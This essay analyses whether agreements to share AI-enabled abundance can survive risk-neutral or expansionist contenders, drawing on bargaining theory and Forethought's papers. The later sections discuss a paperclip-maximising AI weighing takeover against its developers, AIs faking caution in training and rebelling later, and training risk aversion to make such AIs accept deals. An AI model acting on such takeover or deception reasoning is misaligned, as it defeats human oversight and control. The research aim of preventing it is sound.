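# When one contender is risk-neutral or expansionist: can a settlement to share AI-enabled abundance hold?

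## The case for sharing abundance, and the contender it leaves out

Advanced artificial intelligence could multiply the world's output many times over. It could also give whoever develops it first a lead large enough to take control of most of that output. A contender is any state, company, group or AI system with a real chance of winning that race. Without an agreement, each contender faces a gamble in which it could win or lose nearly everything. Under a settlement, the contenders would agree in advance how to divide future resources, so each would be guaranteed a share and none would have to race for everything.

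The case for a settlement starts from the observation that a first house matters more to its owner than a tenth. If contenders feel that way about factories and stars, a guaranteed half of a vast future is nearly as good to them as the whole of it, and much better than a coin flip between the whole and nothing.

Eric Drexler (2018), an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, made this case in a talk at EA Global, a conference in London, and again in an August 2024 essay, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*. "Paretotopian" combines "utopian" with "Pareto-preferred", an economics term for a change that leaves at least one party better off and no one worse off. A Paretotopian future is one that a very wide range of people alive today would strongly prefer to the present.

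### From a fixed pie to a thousandfold one

Drexler begins with two actors dividing a fixed quantity of resources, so whatever one gains, the other loses. The conflict remains when outcomes are measured by utility, a number for how good an outcome is for an actor. Drexler uses logarithmic utility, under which every doubling of an actor's resources is worth the same to it. The loser's loss may then outweigh the winner's gain, but the two still want opposite things.

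If the pie grows by half, both actors can now gain at once. But if one takes 90% of the larger pie, it does far better than it would have by sharing, and the other ends up with less than it started with. Drexler thinks the incentive to grab is still strong at this level of growth, even with logarithmic utility.

If the pie then grows a thousandfold, a tenth of it is far more than either actor had before, so even a lopsided division leaves both much richer. The gain from raising a share from 50% to 90% also looks small compared with the gain from the growth itself.

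Drexler makes the argument with diagrams, but it can also be made with numbers. Suppose two actors start with equal resources, and one can either accept half of the new pie or try to take 90%. If the attempt fails, that actor keeps only what it started with. The table gives each share as a multiple of the starting amount, and the chance of success above which the attempt is worth making.

| Size of the pie | Half share | 90% share | 10% share | Chance needed, logarithmic utility | Chance needed, linear utility |
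|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1 | 1.8 | 0.2 | any | any |
| 50% larger | 1.5 | 2.7 | 0.3 | 41% | 29% |
| 1,000 times larger | 1,000 | 1,800 | 200 | 92% | 56% |

Going from half to 90% multiplies an actor's holdings by 1.8, which adds the same logarithmic utility in every row, however large the pie. But a larger pie means the actor puts more at risk. In powers of ten, an equal split of the thousandfold pie is a gain of 3, while a 90% share is a gain of about 3.26. Risking the 3 to win another 0.26 makes sense only for an actor that is almost sure of success. Drexler argues that "greed brings risk" because trying to take everything provokes a conflict that a fair offer would not, and that the attempt has negative value once an actor allows for the chance of losing. He adds that some desires have a natural limit, and that information, which many can use at once, will make up more of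 what people want.

Drexler adopts the logarithmic curve "for illustrative purposes" and says in a footnote to the essay that it misdescribes most people, who would care far more about going from $100,000 a year to $200,000 than from $100 million to $200 million. A logarithmic curve rates the two steps as equal. Correcting for this helps his case, since it makes the last share of resources worth even less. His case is weaker if utility flattens more slowly than the logarithmic curve does. If utility rises with the square root of resources, for example, the 92% in the table drops to 74%.

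The argument holds only if decision-makers face something close to a single choice about the whole expansion. The same footnote mentions this condition, but it deserves more attention. A thousandfold increase is about seventeen successive increases of 50%. If an actor with logarithmic utility makes a new decision at each one, the middle row of the table applies every time, and a 41% chance is enough to justify a grab.

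### What a gamble is worth

The last column of the table shows how much depends on the shape of the curve. A coin flip that pays $100 or nothing, with an average payout of $50, illustrates the difference.

The first agent's utility is the square root of its money. It gets a utility of 10 from $100 and 0 from nothing, so the flip has an expected utility of 5, the same as a sure $25. Economists call this equally good sure amount the gamble's certainty equivalent. The agent is risk-averse because its utility curve is concave, meaning that it flattens as money accumulates. It would prefer a sure $40 to the flip.

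If utility equals the amount of money, the curve is a straight line and the certainty equivalent is $50. This agent is risk-neutral and turns down the $40. If utility is the square of the money, the curve is convex, with each extra dollar worth more than the last. The flip then has an expected utility of 5,000, and the certainty equivalent is about $71. This agent is risk-acceptant and would turn down a sure $60.

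One person can combine these shapes. Stefánsson points out in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk* that many people both gamble in casinos and insure their houses, and that economists have tried to explain this with a curve that bends upward over small sums and flattens over large ones. In a race over the future, the part of the curve that matters runs from almost nothing to almost everything, and a contender's behaviour with ordinary budgets may be a poor guide to it.

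Here, "risk-averse" means that extra resources are worth less and less to the actor, not that the actor dislikes risk as such. Mogensen (2022), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, explains the difference. In orthodox decision theory, diminishing returns are the only possible source of risk aversion about a good. The philosopher Lara Buchak has defended a rival theory in which a rational person may also give extra weight to the worst outcomes, which she calls risk avoidance. One way to model it is to square the probability of doing better than the worst case. Someone who values money linearly but squares this probability would treat a 50% chance of $100 as a 25% chance and so value it at $25, the same as an orthodox agent whose utility is the square root of money.

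So two agents can make the same choice for different reasons. Drexler's argument concerns only agents who settle because further resources matter less to them, which is the effect abundance is supposed to have. A leader who signs a settlement out of fear of the risk has not become easier to satisfy, and a less fearful successor with the same ambitions might not sign.

### The contender with a price and the contender without one

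Drexler's choice of curve builds risk aversion into the argument. *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, applies similar reasoning to a deal between the United States and China and works out the numbers. It explicitly assumes that both powers are risk-averse about their share of future resources.

A contender can fail to fit that assumption because it values resources linearly. Forethought notes that impartial moral values may scale more or less linearly with resources, and someone who thinks a second galaxy full of happy lives is as good as the first has little reason to settle for one. The contender could also be an AI. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) describes one that values paperclips linearly and gives itself a 50% chance of taking over the universe. A deal could keep it from trying, but on terrible terms,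 since the AI would have to receive more than half of the universe's resources.

Being risk-neutral also doesn't stop an actor from making deals. In an example from Forethought's paper on early agreements, Annie is risk-neutral and Bob has logarithmic utility. They will share either 200 units or 20, with equal odds, and each owns half. Bob promises Annie 30 units if the total is 200, and Annie promises Bob 8 if it is 20. The deal raises Annie's average from 55 to 66 and Bob's certainty equivalent from about 32 to about 35, so both are better off. Annie's attitude to risk doesn't make her more likely than Bob to break her promise.

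But Annie ends up with either 130 units or 2, a much riskier gamble than the one she began with, and Bob compensated her for taking it. A settlement with guaranteed shares instead offers certainty, which Bob values highly and Annie doesn't value. She will therefore join only if her share is at least as large as what she expects to win on average by racing.

An expansionist departs from the assumption in another way, because no amount of resources or control would be enough for it. Wanting ever more doesn't determine how an actor treats gambles, so an expansionist can be cautious. Forethought's proposal for training AIs gives an extreme example. It recommends the utility function u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw), where w is wealth and α sets how fast extra wealth loses its value. Utility always rises with wealth, so an AI that followed this function would always prefer more to less, but utility approaches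 a ceiling of 1. With wealth in dollars and α at 0.01, the AI would choose a 51% chance of about $394 over a 50% chance of ruling the universe. Such an AI could want an unlimited number of paperclips and still be satisfied, for now, with a small payment.

Someone who always wants more can also be honourable, at least in fiction. *All About Concave and Convex Agents*, an informal forum post, tells a story about two old friends, Amicus, who is content, and Vespasian, who "will always want more". Neither has ever broken a vow. Before they know whether they will be poor or rich, they agree that Vespasian will give Amicus money if they turn out poor and that Amicus will give back the same amount if they turn out rich. Both gain from the agreement because Amicus's utility curve is concave and Vespasian's is convex. The story shows that the two traits can coherently go together, but not that a state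 or an AI with Vespasian's appetite would behave as he does.

The same post also describes a much less agreeable convex agent, whose utility doubles with every extra unit of resources. It owns the whole Earth except for one townhouse, where the last human guards a bomb that could destroy everything. The agent attacks for a one-in-eighty-billion chance of success. Readers objected that such an agent would ruin itself by gambling long before it became powerful, and they are probably right. A risk-neutral contender is less prone to this because it turns down bets with bad average returns, so it is a more plausible rival late in a race.

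An expansionist may well accept an offer that beats its present odds, as the timid AI does. But no amount is enough for it, so a settlement can at best satisfy it for a while. If it dislikes long odds, it can take its share and wait for better ones. If it wants control over the other contenders, there may be no offer it would accept even temporarily, because a settlement is meant to keep the others free from that control.

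Drexler sees part of this difficulty. He is fairly relaxed about rivalry over rank, since relative positions can survive while everyone gets richer. In the talk, the billionaires stay on top and build starships, while the global poor get orbital spacecraft. But he writes in the essay that the wish for power over others "remains problematic", and he connects it to unequal actors' fears about their security. He asserts that a stable defence is possible even when one side holds far more than the other, but leaves the demonstration for later work.

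That missing demonstration matters a lot once a single contender doesn't fit the assumption. If everyone fits it, nobody has much reason to attack, and weak defences do little harm. But suppose two contenders agree to keep to their shares while a third goes on racing. If the third wins, it can take their shares too, so the agreement guarantees them nothing. Knowing this, the first two may start racing again, although neither would choose the gamble for its own sake. The question is whether one such contender undoes the settlement for everyone, including those who would have been content with a share.

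## What a risk-neutral contender will accept

Whether one risk-neutral contender can undo a settlement depends first on what share, if any, it would accept. If the others can give up that much, they can secure its agreement and turn to the harder problem of keeping the deal. If no share would satisfy it, they can't win its agreement by offering a larger one.

Forethought's paper on early agreements models a race in which the United States and China each have a 50% chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to take nearly everything. Each starts with 10 units of resources. The winner ends up with 10,000 and the loser with 1. Both powers have logarithmic utility.

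If utility is the base-10 logarithm of units held, winning is worth 4 and losing is worth 0, so the gamble is worth 2 on average. A guaranteed 100 units is also worth 2, so each power's certainty equivalent is 100 units, or 1% of the total, and each will accept anything above that. Together they need 200 units, which leaves a surplus of 9,800 to divide. The bargaining range, meaning the set of splits that both prefer to the no-deal gamble, runs from 1% to 99%.

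The surplus shrinks as the odds become lopsided. A power with a chance p of winning needs 10^(4p) units, or about 3,981 at 90% and 9,120 at 99%. The surplus falls from 98% of the total at even odds to 60% when one power has a 90% chance, and to 9% when it has a 99% chance. An even split suits both powers as long as neither has more than about a 92% chance of winning.

Racing destroys nothing in this model. The winner gets the same 10,000 units that the two powers would have shared under a settlement, so the surplus from settling exists only because both powers dislike the gamble.

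### Making one side linear

Forethought keeps both powers logarithmic. The variations that follow are new arithmetic on its numbers, not results from the paper.

Suppose one of the two powers values resources linearly. An even chance of getting 10,000 units or 1 unit is worth 5,000.5 units to it, so it needs at least that many to settle. Its cautious rival still needs only 100, which leaves a surplus of about 4,900 units. A deal is therefore still possible, but the linear power must get between 50% and 99% of everything, where a logarithmic one would have accepted 1%.

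That minimum is what the linear power would win on average, so it rises and falls with the power's chance of winning. With a 10% chance, the power would sign for slightly more than 10%. Even with a 50% chance, an equal split leaves it only half a unit short.

The minimum share a linear power will accept becomes a problem when that power is the favourite. If it has a 90% chance of winning, the surplus is about 1,000 units, compared with about 6,000 between two logarithmic powers with the same odds. At 99%, the surplus is about 99 units, compared with 879. The surplus is largest, at about 6,500 units, when the linear power has roughly a 24% chance of winning.

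More abundance doesn't help much with this. If the total grows to a million units and the loser still gets 1, the cautious power's minimum falls from 1% of the total to 0.1%, but the linear power still wants half. Drexler's argument that greater abundance makes people easier to satisfy therefore applies only to the cautious power.

One of Forethought's conclusions still holds when one power is linear. The paper argues that both sides should make a deal early, because neither can expect the odds to drift in a particular direction, and any movement away from even odds reduces the surplus by more than an equal movement towards them would increase it. Suppose the linear power waits, and its 50% chance becomes either 30% or 70%, with equal probability. The minimum it will accept still averages about 5,000 units. But the cautious power's minimum becomes either 631 or 16, which averages 323 instead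 of 100, so waiting shrinks their combined surplus by about 220 units on average.

### Who gets the surplus

The bargaining range rules out some splits but doesn't predict which of the rest the two sides would choose. For that, economists often use the Nash bargaining solution, which picks the split that maximises the product of the two sides' gains in utility over having no deal.

Two powers with logarithmic utility and equal odds of winning divide the pie 50/50. If one instead has linear utility and receives x units, the product of the two powers' gains from settling is (x − 5,000.5) × (log₁₀(10,000 − x) − 2). This product is about 3,490 when the linear power gets 75% of the pie and about 3,150 when it gets 95%. It peaks at about 4,130 near x = 8,620, which gives the linear power about 86% of the pie.

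About two-thirds of that shift comes from the linear power's higher minimum. If the two sides took their minimums and halved the surplus, the split would be 75/25. The rest comes from the shape of the cautious power's utility curve. Once it has a thousand units or so, another thousand matters little to it, so it gives them up readily.

This is an instance of a theorem Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler proved in 1981, that replacing a bargainer with a more risk-averse one leaves its opponent better off under the Nash solution. Rausser and Simon (2016), in *Nash bargaining and risk aversion*, restate the result and describe it as widely accepted. Rasmusen (2020), in *Back to Bargaining Basics*, reaches a similar conclusion using a model in which each player chooses how tough to be, and toughness always raises the risk that talks break down. The more risk-averse player gets the smaller share.

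Caution therefore reduces the cautious power's share, and abundance reduces it further. Under the Nash split, the cautious power gets about 14% of 10,000 units but only about 9% of a million. The smaller percentage still gives it far more units, and even in the 10,000-unit version it gets about 1,380, nearly fourteen times its minimum. It therefore has very little reason to refuse these terms, even though it has good reason to resent them.

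The theorem also has limits, which *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes* (Roth and Rothblum, 1982) examines by considering agreements that are gambles and could leave a party worse off than if it had never agreed. A more risk-averse party must then get better terms to compensate it for the risk. A settlement over AI could easily be such a gamble, since a contender that stops racing may be far behind if the deal collapses. Suppose the cautious power thinks a collapse would leave it with 1 unit. If the chance of collapse is 10%, the minimum it will accept rises from 100 units to about 167. At 20% it is 316, and at 50% it is the entire pie.

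Rausser and Simon call the link between caution and weakness fragile. They show that for any bargainer there is another who is tougher against every opponent, despite being more averse to every gamble except those that risk a breakdown or something comparably bad. Under the Nash solution, fear of the worst outcomes weakens a bargainer, but its attitude to gambles between good outcomes makes no difference.

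A real contender could value the tenth galaxy as much as the first and still dread defeat. For example, a power that holds 10 units today might value gains above that linearly, but consider losing a race and falling to 1 unit as bad as winning 10,000 would be good. At even odds, racing is worth no more to it than keeping its 10 units, so it would accept any settlement that gave it more than 10. Such a power is not risk-neutral over the whole range, although its talk about galaxies would suggest that it was. A contender that values gains linearly will hold out for a large share only if it is also fairly calm about losing.

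### What a linear contender can sell

Risk neutrality can also make a contender useful to the others. *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (Tomasik, 2013), an essay on how factions competing for the future could share it, compares this to insurance. An insurer hardly minds gaining or losing a few million dollars, but its customers mind a great deal, so both benefit when the insurer takes on the customers' risk. Tomasik expects strong pressure towards compromise if even one side is risk-averse.

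The deal between Annie and Bob works the same way. Bob gives up an average of 11 units, which Annie gains as profit. He still accepts because going from 10 units to 18 in the bad case raises his utility by 0.26, while going from 100 to 70 in the good case lowers it by only 0.15.

The great powers could make the same trade if they didn't know how much there would be to divide. Suppose the total is equally likely to be 10,000 units or 1,000, and each power would again have a 50% chance of winning a race for it. The linear power now needs an average of about 2,750 units to settle, which half of the total would provide. The cautious power would get the other half, either 5,000 or 500 units, which it values as much as a guaranteed 1,581.

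But the linear power doesn't care which pie its expected 2,750 units come from. It could take about 5,500 units of the large pie and nothing from the small one. The cautious power would then hold about 4,500 units if the pie is large and 1,000 if it is small. Its certainty equivalent would rise by a third, to about 2,121, while the linear power's expected share would stay the same. However, the linear power would have to honour the deal even if the pie turned out small and it got nothing.

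The negotiators should therefore offer a risk-neutral contender part of its share as a gamble, rather than simply a larger fixed percentage. The contender needs no extra compensation for bearing risk, so the negotiators can keep more of the guaranteed share for themselves.

### More contenders and other tastes

The next table applies the same method to other groups of contenders, all with equal chances of winning. In the rows with a catastrophe, racing has a 10% chance of leaving everyone with 1 unit.

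| Contenders | Least each will accept | Left over from 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Two logarithmic | 100 each | 9,800 |
| One linear, one logarithmic | 5,000.5 and 100 | about 4,900 |
| Two linear | 5,000.5 each | none |
| Five logarithmic | 6.3 each | about 9,970 |
| One linear, four logarithmic | 2,000.8, and 6.3 each | about 7,970 |
| Five linear | 2,000.8 each | none |
| One linear, one logarithmic, 10% catastrophe | about 4,500 and 63 | about 5,440 |
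| Two linear, 10% catastrophe | about 4,500 each | about 1,000 |
| One with utility r², one logarithmic | about 7,071 and 100 | about 2,830 |
| Two with utility r² | about 7,071 each | none |
| One that values only total control, one logarithmic | everything, and 100 | none |

A single risk-neutral contender never empties the bargaining range on its own. It will accept a share equal to its average winnings from the race, a risk-averse contender will accept less than its average winnings, and the averages add up to the whole pie. (Strictly, they add up to slightly more, because each loser keeps 1 unit, but this matters only when one side is almost certain to win.) This holds for any concave utility curve, as long as everyone agrees on the odds.

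With five contenders, a risk-neutral one is easier to satisfy because its chance of winning is only 20%. It would sign for about a fifth of the total, and the other four, if cautious, would sign for almost nothing. A deal is possible even if four of the five are risk-neutral. The one cautious contender would win 2,000 units on average by racing but would accept about 6, which leaves about 1,990 to reward everyone for signing.

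In the five-player version of the Nash solution, the linear contender could extract about 64% of everything, leaving about 9% for each of its four rivals, although all five are equally strong. This figure is less trustworthy than the two-player one because, as Rasmusen notes, Nash's axioms extend to any number of players, but there is no standard model of how a larger group would bargain to an agreement. The four rivals might combine against the linear contender rather than accept its demand for 64%.

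If every contender's utility is linear in resources, none will give up expected resources for certainty, and the surplus from settling vanishes. Apart from the odd unit that losers keep, they are indifferent between a guaranteed half and an even chance at the whole, so they may still accept a settlement. Tomasik makes the same point about a paperclip maximiser and a staple maximiser with incompatible goals.

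He also describes how linear contenders can gain by trading if they want different things. One that runs simulations of happy minds needs stars for energy, and one that makes paperclips needs planets for their iron and carbon. Suppose each places 80% of the total value on the resource it prefers and 20% on the other. If they race, each gets 50% of what it could want on average, but if they trade stars for planets, each gets 80%. Two linear contenders that want everything for the same purpose can't make this trade.

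### When racing is costly

Anything that makes racing less attractive will lead an indifferent contender to prefer a deal. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, built an influential theory of war on this observation. He asks why two sides that know fighting is destructive don't agree on the likely outcome in advance and avoid the destruction.

In his model, state A wins a war with probability p, and the war costs the two states c_A and c_B. For risk-neutral states, the bargaining range runs from p − c_A to p + c_B. In his example, two parties are dividing $100, and either can pay $20 to fight for an even chance at the whole sum. Fighting is worth $30 to each, so both do better with any split from $31/$69 to $69/$31. Risk aversion widens this range, and if both sides are risk-averse, a range exists even when war costs nothing, which is the case Forethought models.

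A shared risk of catastrophe acts like Fearon's cost. A 10% risk lowers each linear power's minimum from about 5,000 units to about 4,500, so either power's share can fall anywhere from 45% to 55% and both will accept the split. This narrow range depends on both powers believing in the danger.

It also depends on whether they agree about who would win. Fearon points out that if both parties in his $100 example were certain of victory, each would demand at least $80 and no split could satisfy both. He argues that rational states with the same information should agree on the odds, so lasting disagreement must come from information that only one side has. AI developers keep much of what their systems can do secret, so such disagreement seems likely in a race between them.

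The model shows how much overconfidence a settlement can survive for each pairing of powers. If both powers overrate their own chances by the same amount and there is no risk of catastrophe, two logarithmic powers can still find a split when each thinks it has a 92% chance of winning. If one is linear, the limit is about 82%. If both are linear, the range of acceptable splits is already empty at 50%. Adding the 10% risk of catastrophe raises that limit only to about 55%, measured as the chance of winning if the race doesn't end in catastrophe. A linear contender therefore makes a settlement harder to reach partly by leaving less room for the mistakes that real negotiators make.

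### Contenders that prefer the gamble

A risk-acceptant contender demands more than its average winnings. If its utility is the square of its resources, an even chance at 10,000 units is worth about as much to it as a certain 7,071. If its rival has logarithmic utility, a surplus of about 2,830 units remains to be divided, and the Nash bargaining solution gives the risk-acceptant side roughly 91% of the total and its rival 9%. But two risk-acceptant contenders would need 14,142 units between them, and a 10% risk of catastrophe would reduce that only slightly. The risk would have to reach 50% before an equal split could satisfy both.

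The number of contenders with squared utility also matters. In a race among five equal contenders, each with a 20% chance of winning, a contender with squared utility needs about 4,472 units to accept a deal. A deal can include two of them and three logarithmic contenders, with about 1,040 units to spare, but it can't include three with squared utility.

Tomasik thinks risk-seeking agents are rare but worth some caution. He imagines one that thinks the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size, and would therefore prefer a 50% chance of getting all the matter within reach to a guarantee of half. Fearon compares a risk-seeking leader to a compulsive gambler who accepts one bet after another until his state and regime are gone. He doubts that many leaders have had such preferences, and names Hitler as a possible exception.

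Both remarks are probably right about ordinary politics, but they offer little reassurance about a race that one side expects to settle everything, because a contender that takes gambles and needs to win only once has less time to be ruined by them.

The worst case is a contender that values only total control. It values 99% of the future no more than nothing, so it prefers racing to any split, and the bargaining range is empty even if its rival would settle for 100 units. In Fearon's terms, the prize is indivisible. He accepts that an indivisible prize could in principle lead rational states to war, and gives the example of the dispute over which prince should take the Spanish throne, which led to the Franco-Prussian War. But he thinks most prizes only look indivisible, because states can pay each other or link one issue to another, as when the United States bought Louisiana from France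 and Alaska from Russia.

A contender that wants only control gains nothing from such payments. A more realistic one also values resources, but places extra value on having no rivals left. Suppose there are 10,000 units to divide, and it values each at 1 but values holding all of them alone at 15,000. If it has an even chance of winning sole control, it needs about 7,500 units to settle, which a cautious rival could easily concede. At these odds, the desire to dominate rules out a split only when sole control makes the whole worth about twice as much to it as the resources alone, or more.

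Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that the two sides have something to agree on in all of these cases. He treats war as a lottery that also harms both sides, so whatever they are fighting over, both would do better to hold a lottery with the same odds and not fight. Companies in a contract dispute may likewise prefer binding arbitration to an expensive trial. The argument applies to indivisible prizes and to risk-acceptant states. Fearon mentions that Mafia dons seem to have used lotteries to share out construction contracts among families.

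Powell's argument applies only if racing causes some loss. In Forethought's model, racing causes none, so a random draw for the whole future gives each side the same chance of winning as the race would. If racing carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, the draw gives each side a 50% chance of everything, compared with 45% from the race. Even two contenders that value only total control should then both prefer the draw.

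But a draw is a poor substitute for a settlement because it guarantees nobody a share. A cautious power that would have been very happy with a tenth of the future faces an even chance of getting almost nothing. In the model, the race, with its risk of catastrophe, is worth 63 units to that power and the draw is worth 100, while an equal split would give it 5,000. The draw also has to bind the loser, which must let its rival take everything even though it may still be strong enough to race. Powell concludes that the real obstacle is that the two sides can't commit to keeping agreements they both prefer to fighting.

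## Why a bargain with the holdout may not last

A risk-neutral contender will settle for a large enough share, and its cautious rivals can usually give it that share and still be better off than if they raced. But a holdout (a contender that refuses to join a settlement) may accept a better offer and then race once it is stronger. It may also reject the offer because it doesn't expect the others to deliver what they promise. Both are commitment problems, in which a bargain everyone would like fails because one side will later gain by breaking it and can't bind itself to keep it.

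### Paying for half the universe

The paperclip-maximising AI in Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* shows how such a deal can fail. It believes it has a 50% chance of taking over. If its developers offer it nothing, it has little reason not to try, because they would modify it or shut it down as soon as it openly began making paperclips, whereas a payment would give it something to lose.

A paperclip-maximizing AI would accept a settlement only if it could turn more than half of everything into paperclips. An AI that held that much would be well placed to seize the rest. It may also not believe that anyone would hand over so much, in which case rebelling is still its best option.

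The AI will also demand a larger share if it doubts that its developers will deliver it. Suppose the AI thinks a rebellion would succeed with probability p, and that the developers would keep their word with probability q. A promised share is then worth only q times its size to the AI, so the AI needs a promise of more than p/q of everything. If p is 50% and q is 80%, it needs more than 62.5%, and if q falls to 51%, it needs more than about 98%. A larger promise gives the developers more reason to break it, which gives the AI more reason to doubt them.

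Smaller deals also require large concessions. Forethought calculates that if a task would lower the AI's chance of takeover from 50% to 49%, the developers would have to promise the AI almost 2% of the universe for that task alone.

### An AI that settles for $394

Forethought recommends training AIs to be satisfied with smaller payments. Under its proposed capped utility function, u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw) with α = 0.01, winning the universe is worth about 1 to an AI and a payment of x dollars is worth 1 − e^(−αx). The AI cooperates if q(1 − e^(−αx)) > p, so the payment must exceed (1/α) × ln(q/(q − p)).

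This is the source of the $394 figure. The table compares that AI with a risk-neutral one for several pairs of probabilities.

| Chance that rebellion succeeds | Chance that the payment arrives | Share a risk-neutral AI needs | Payment the risk-averse AI needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51% | 98% | $394 |
| 50% | 80% | 62.5% | $98 |
| 90% | 95% | 95% | $294 |
| 90% | 85% | no share is enough | no payment is enough |

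Both AIs will make a deal only if they are more likely to be paid than to rebel successfully. Risk aversion changes only the price, but the lower price addresses all three original problems. Developers can easily afford $394, which is about 10 cents a day if the AI discounts future payments at 10% a year. The money would hardly help a takeover, and developers could build a long record of paying such sums.

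Another advantage of this form of utility is that the agent takes the same gambles whatever it already owns, so past payments don't make it bolder. An agent with logarithmic utility would take larger gambles as it grew richer.

The exact value of α, which sets the AI's risk aversion, matters less than one might expect. At one ten-thousandth of the recommended value, the AI is close to risk-neutral over bets of $1,000, yet paying it about $3.94 million would still keep it from rebelling. But if α is too high, the AI will choose to steal $10 with 99% certainty over a 51% chance of $394.

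The condition fails for an AI that is nearly certain of winning. Forethought accepts this and puts its hope in earlier, weaker AIs, which could reveal their misalignment in return for payment and help to align their successors. An AI that is still in training might also take a deal, since what looks like an opportunity to rebel could be a test. But the bargain lasts only while the AI trusts the people paying it more than it trusts its own chances of winning, and its confidence in those chances will probably rise as AIs become more capable.

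### Can developers train this in?

Developers already use some of Forethought's suggested training methods for other purposes. They could describe the AI as risk-averse in the document that sets out its character, or train it on hypothetical choices. More ambitiously, they could offer the AI real gambles, such as $4 for certain or an even chance of $10, reward the choice that fits the formula, and let the AI spend its winnings after some vetting. They could also link its pay to its score on ordinary training tasks, so that it learned to be capable and risk-averse at once.

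The most serious doubt is whether an AI that learned caution on small bets would stay cautious when given a real chance at world domination, since developers can't safely train it on that gamble. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) used several methods to make a small model, Qwen3-8B, choose cautiously at low stakes, then investigated whether it would do the same at astronomical ones. Forethought says the caution carried over substantially but imperfectly.

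In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) gave two Qwen and two Gemma models a written description of a risk-averse character, then trained each to behave as if it always had the description. They compared these models with others trained directly on a standard set of gambles. When they changed the format, for example by replacing percentages with words like "likely", the best character-trained versions of the two Qwen models made the intended choice 90% and 95% of the time, while the directly trained versions did so between 46% and 57% of the time. On the Gemma models, direct training did as well or better.

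As a side effect, the larger Gemma model became too cautious and refused good bets whenever the choice was close. All four models also expressed a stronger preference for immediate reward, which could matter for a settlement because an agent that cares less about the future has less to lose when an agreement breaks down.

Without such training, current models are far from cautious enough. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) measured how much of a gamble's average value models would give up for certainty. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 would give up about 5% at the lowest stakes and roughly 15% at $10 million, while Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick stayed close to risk-neutral throughout. An AI willing to give up 15% of the average value of a 50% chance at everything would still want more than 42% of everything in a settlement. It is mildly encouraging that some models became more cautious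 as the stakes rose, but that trend would have to continue a very long way.

An AI might also fake caution during training and rebel later. Forethought replies that risk aversion is a broad target, because developers can tolerate an AI that values paperclips as long as it values them with sharply diminishing returns. It also thinks training could instil risk aversion before the AI understood enough to deceive anyone, and cites an experiment in which 32 examples were enough to make GPT-4o choose cautiously. The experiment shows that a model can pick up the behaviour quickly, but it is much weaker evidence about a more capable model's preferences.

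The paper has better answers to some other objections:

- **Outsiders could bribe the AI.** If the AI thinks its developers are 51% likely to pay $394 and an outsider is at most 50% likely to pay, even an offer of the whole universe won't win it over. A credible threat to its payments might, however.
- **The AI could reason its way out of caution.** Many risk-averse agents would accept a long series of gambles that they would refuse one at a time, which could lead them to abandon their caution. An agent with Forethought's function doesn't face this conflict, because it also rejects the series if it rejects each independent gamble.
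- **The AI could seize power to prevent a disaster.** Forethought replies that the AI would value softening a disaster almost as much as preventing it, so a likelier payment that it could spend on softening one would still beat a less likely takeover.

The proposal is worth testing, but it applies only to AIs whose developers choose to use it. Nobody can train the leaders of a rival state in this way, so a bargain with them must still deal with the second of the three problems, that payment strengthens the recipient.

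### When each concession raises the next demand

Some concessions strengthen the side that receives them, a problem Fearon examined in a 1996 paper, *Bargaining over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*. When Germany obtained the Sudetenland in 1938, for example, it also gained Czechoslovakia's border fortifications. In a race to build advanced AI, computing power and chip factories would likewise strengthen the side that received them.

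Such concessions can lead to further demands. Suppose a risk-neutral holdout has 40% of all resources and a 50% chance of winning a race for the rest. Racing uses up no resources, and the loser is left with almost nothing. The holdout demands a share equal to its chance of winning, and its rival agrees. The larger share improves the holdout's chance of winning, so it demands more. Each extra percentage point of resources adds half a point to that chance in one version of the example and 0.9 of a point in another.

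| Concessions so far | Share, weak effect | Chance of winning, weak effect | Share, strong effect | Chance of winning, strong effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 50% | 40% | 50% |
| 1 | 50% | 55% | 50% | 59% |
| 2 | 55% | 57.5% | 59% | 67% |
| 4 | 58.8% | 59.4% | 74% | 81% |
| 8 | 59.9% | 60.0% | 97% | 100% |
| 9 | 60.0% | 60.0% | 100% | 100% |

With the weak effect, each demand is half the size of the previous one, and the holdout's share settles at 60%. With the strong effect, the demands shrink so slowly that the ninth takes everything the rival has left. In general, if each point of resources adds k points to the chance of winning, the concessions add up to the first demand divided by 1 − k. Here the first demand is 10 points and the rival has 60 to give, so the rival keeps something only if k is below about 0.83.

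If racing carries a 10% risk of catastrophe for everyone, the holdout demands a share equal to only 90% of its chance of winning. Even the strong sequence then stops at about 66%.

The holdout's preferences also matter. A contender with logarithmic utility that held 40% of everything would need a 90% chance of winning before it preferred to race. With a 50% chance of winning, it could make no credible demand, so the sequence would never begin.

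The rival has to decide whether to start conceding. In the 10,000-unit model, a cautious rival values an even chance in a race at 100 units. With the weak effect, conceding eventually leaves it with 4,000, so it should concede. With the strong effect, conceding leaves it with nothing, so it should race immediately, while its odds are still even. It would have preferred to give the holdout half if the holdout could have promised to stop there. If racing destroys anything, the holdout would also have been better off with that half.

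Fearon finds that such bargaining doesn't have to end in war. If power shifts smoothly with each concession, the losing side may keep conceding because each concession is less harmful to it than a war. That makes sense for a government that values the years before the final outcome, but it is less convincing for a settlement meant to divide the long-run future, where the final shares matter most.

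Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* traces breakdowns of this kind to large, rapid shifts in power. These shifts can happen without any concession, for example when one contender is about to finish a much better AI system or when a holdout grows faster on the share it already has. The side gaining power can't credibly promise not to use its new strength, so the other side may prefer to fight first.

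How large a shift in the odds the weaker side will tolerate depends on its own preferences. Suppose the odds are even today, but the holdout will soon be the favourite. Its rival can race now, or wait and then offer the holdout the smallest share it will accept. If the rival has logarithmic utility, it should wait unless the holdout's chance of winning will rise above 99%. A risk-neutral rival should race before any shift, although a 10% risk of catastrophe from racing would make it tolerate a rise to about 61%. As in the bargaining model, caution leaves the weaker side with a smaller share, but it also makes that side less inclined to race instead of bargaining.

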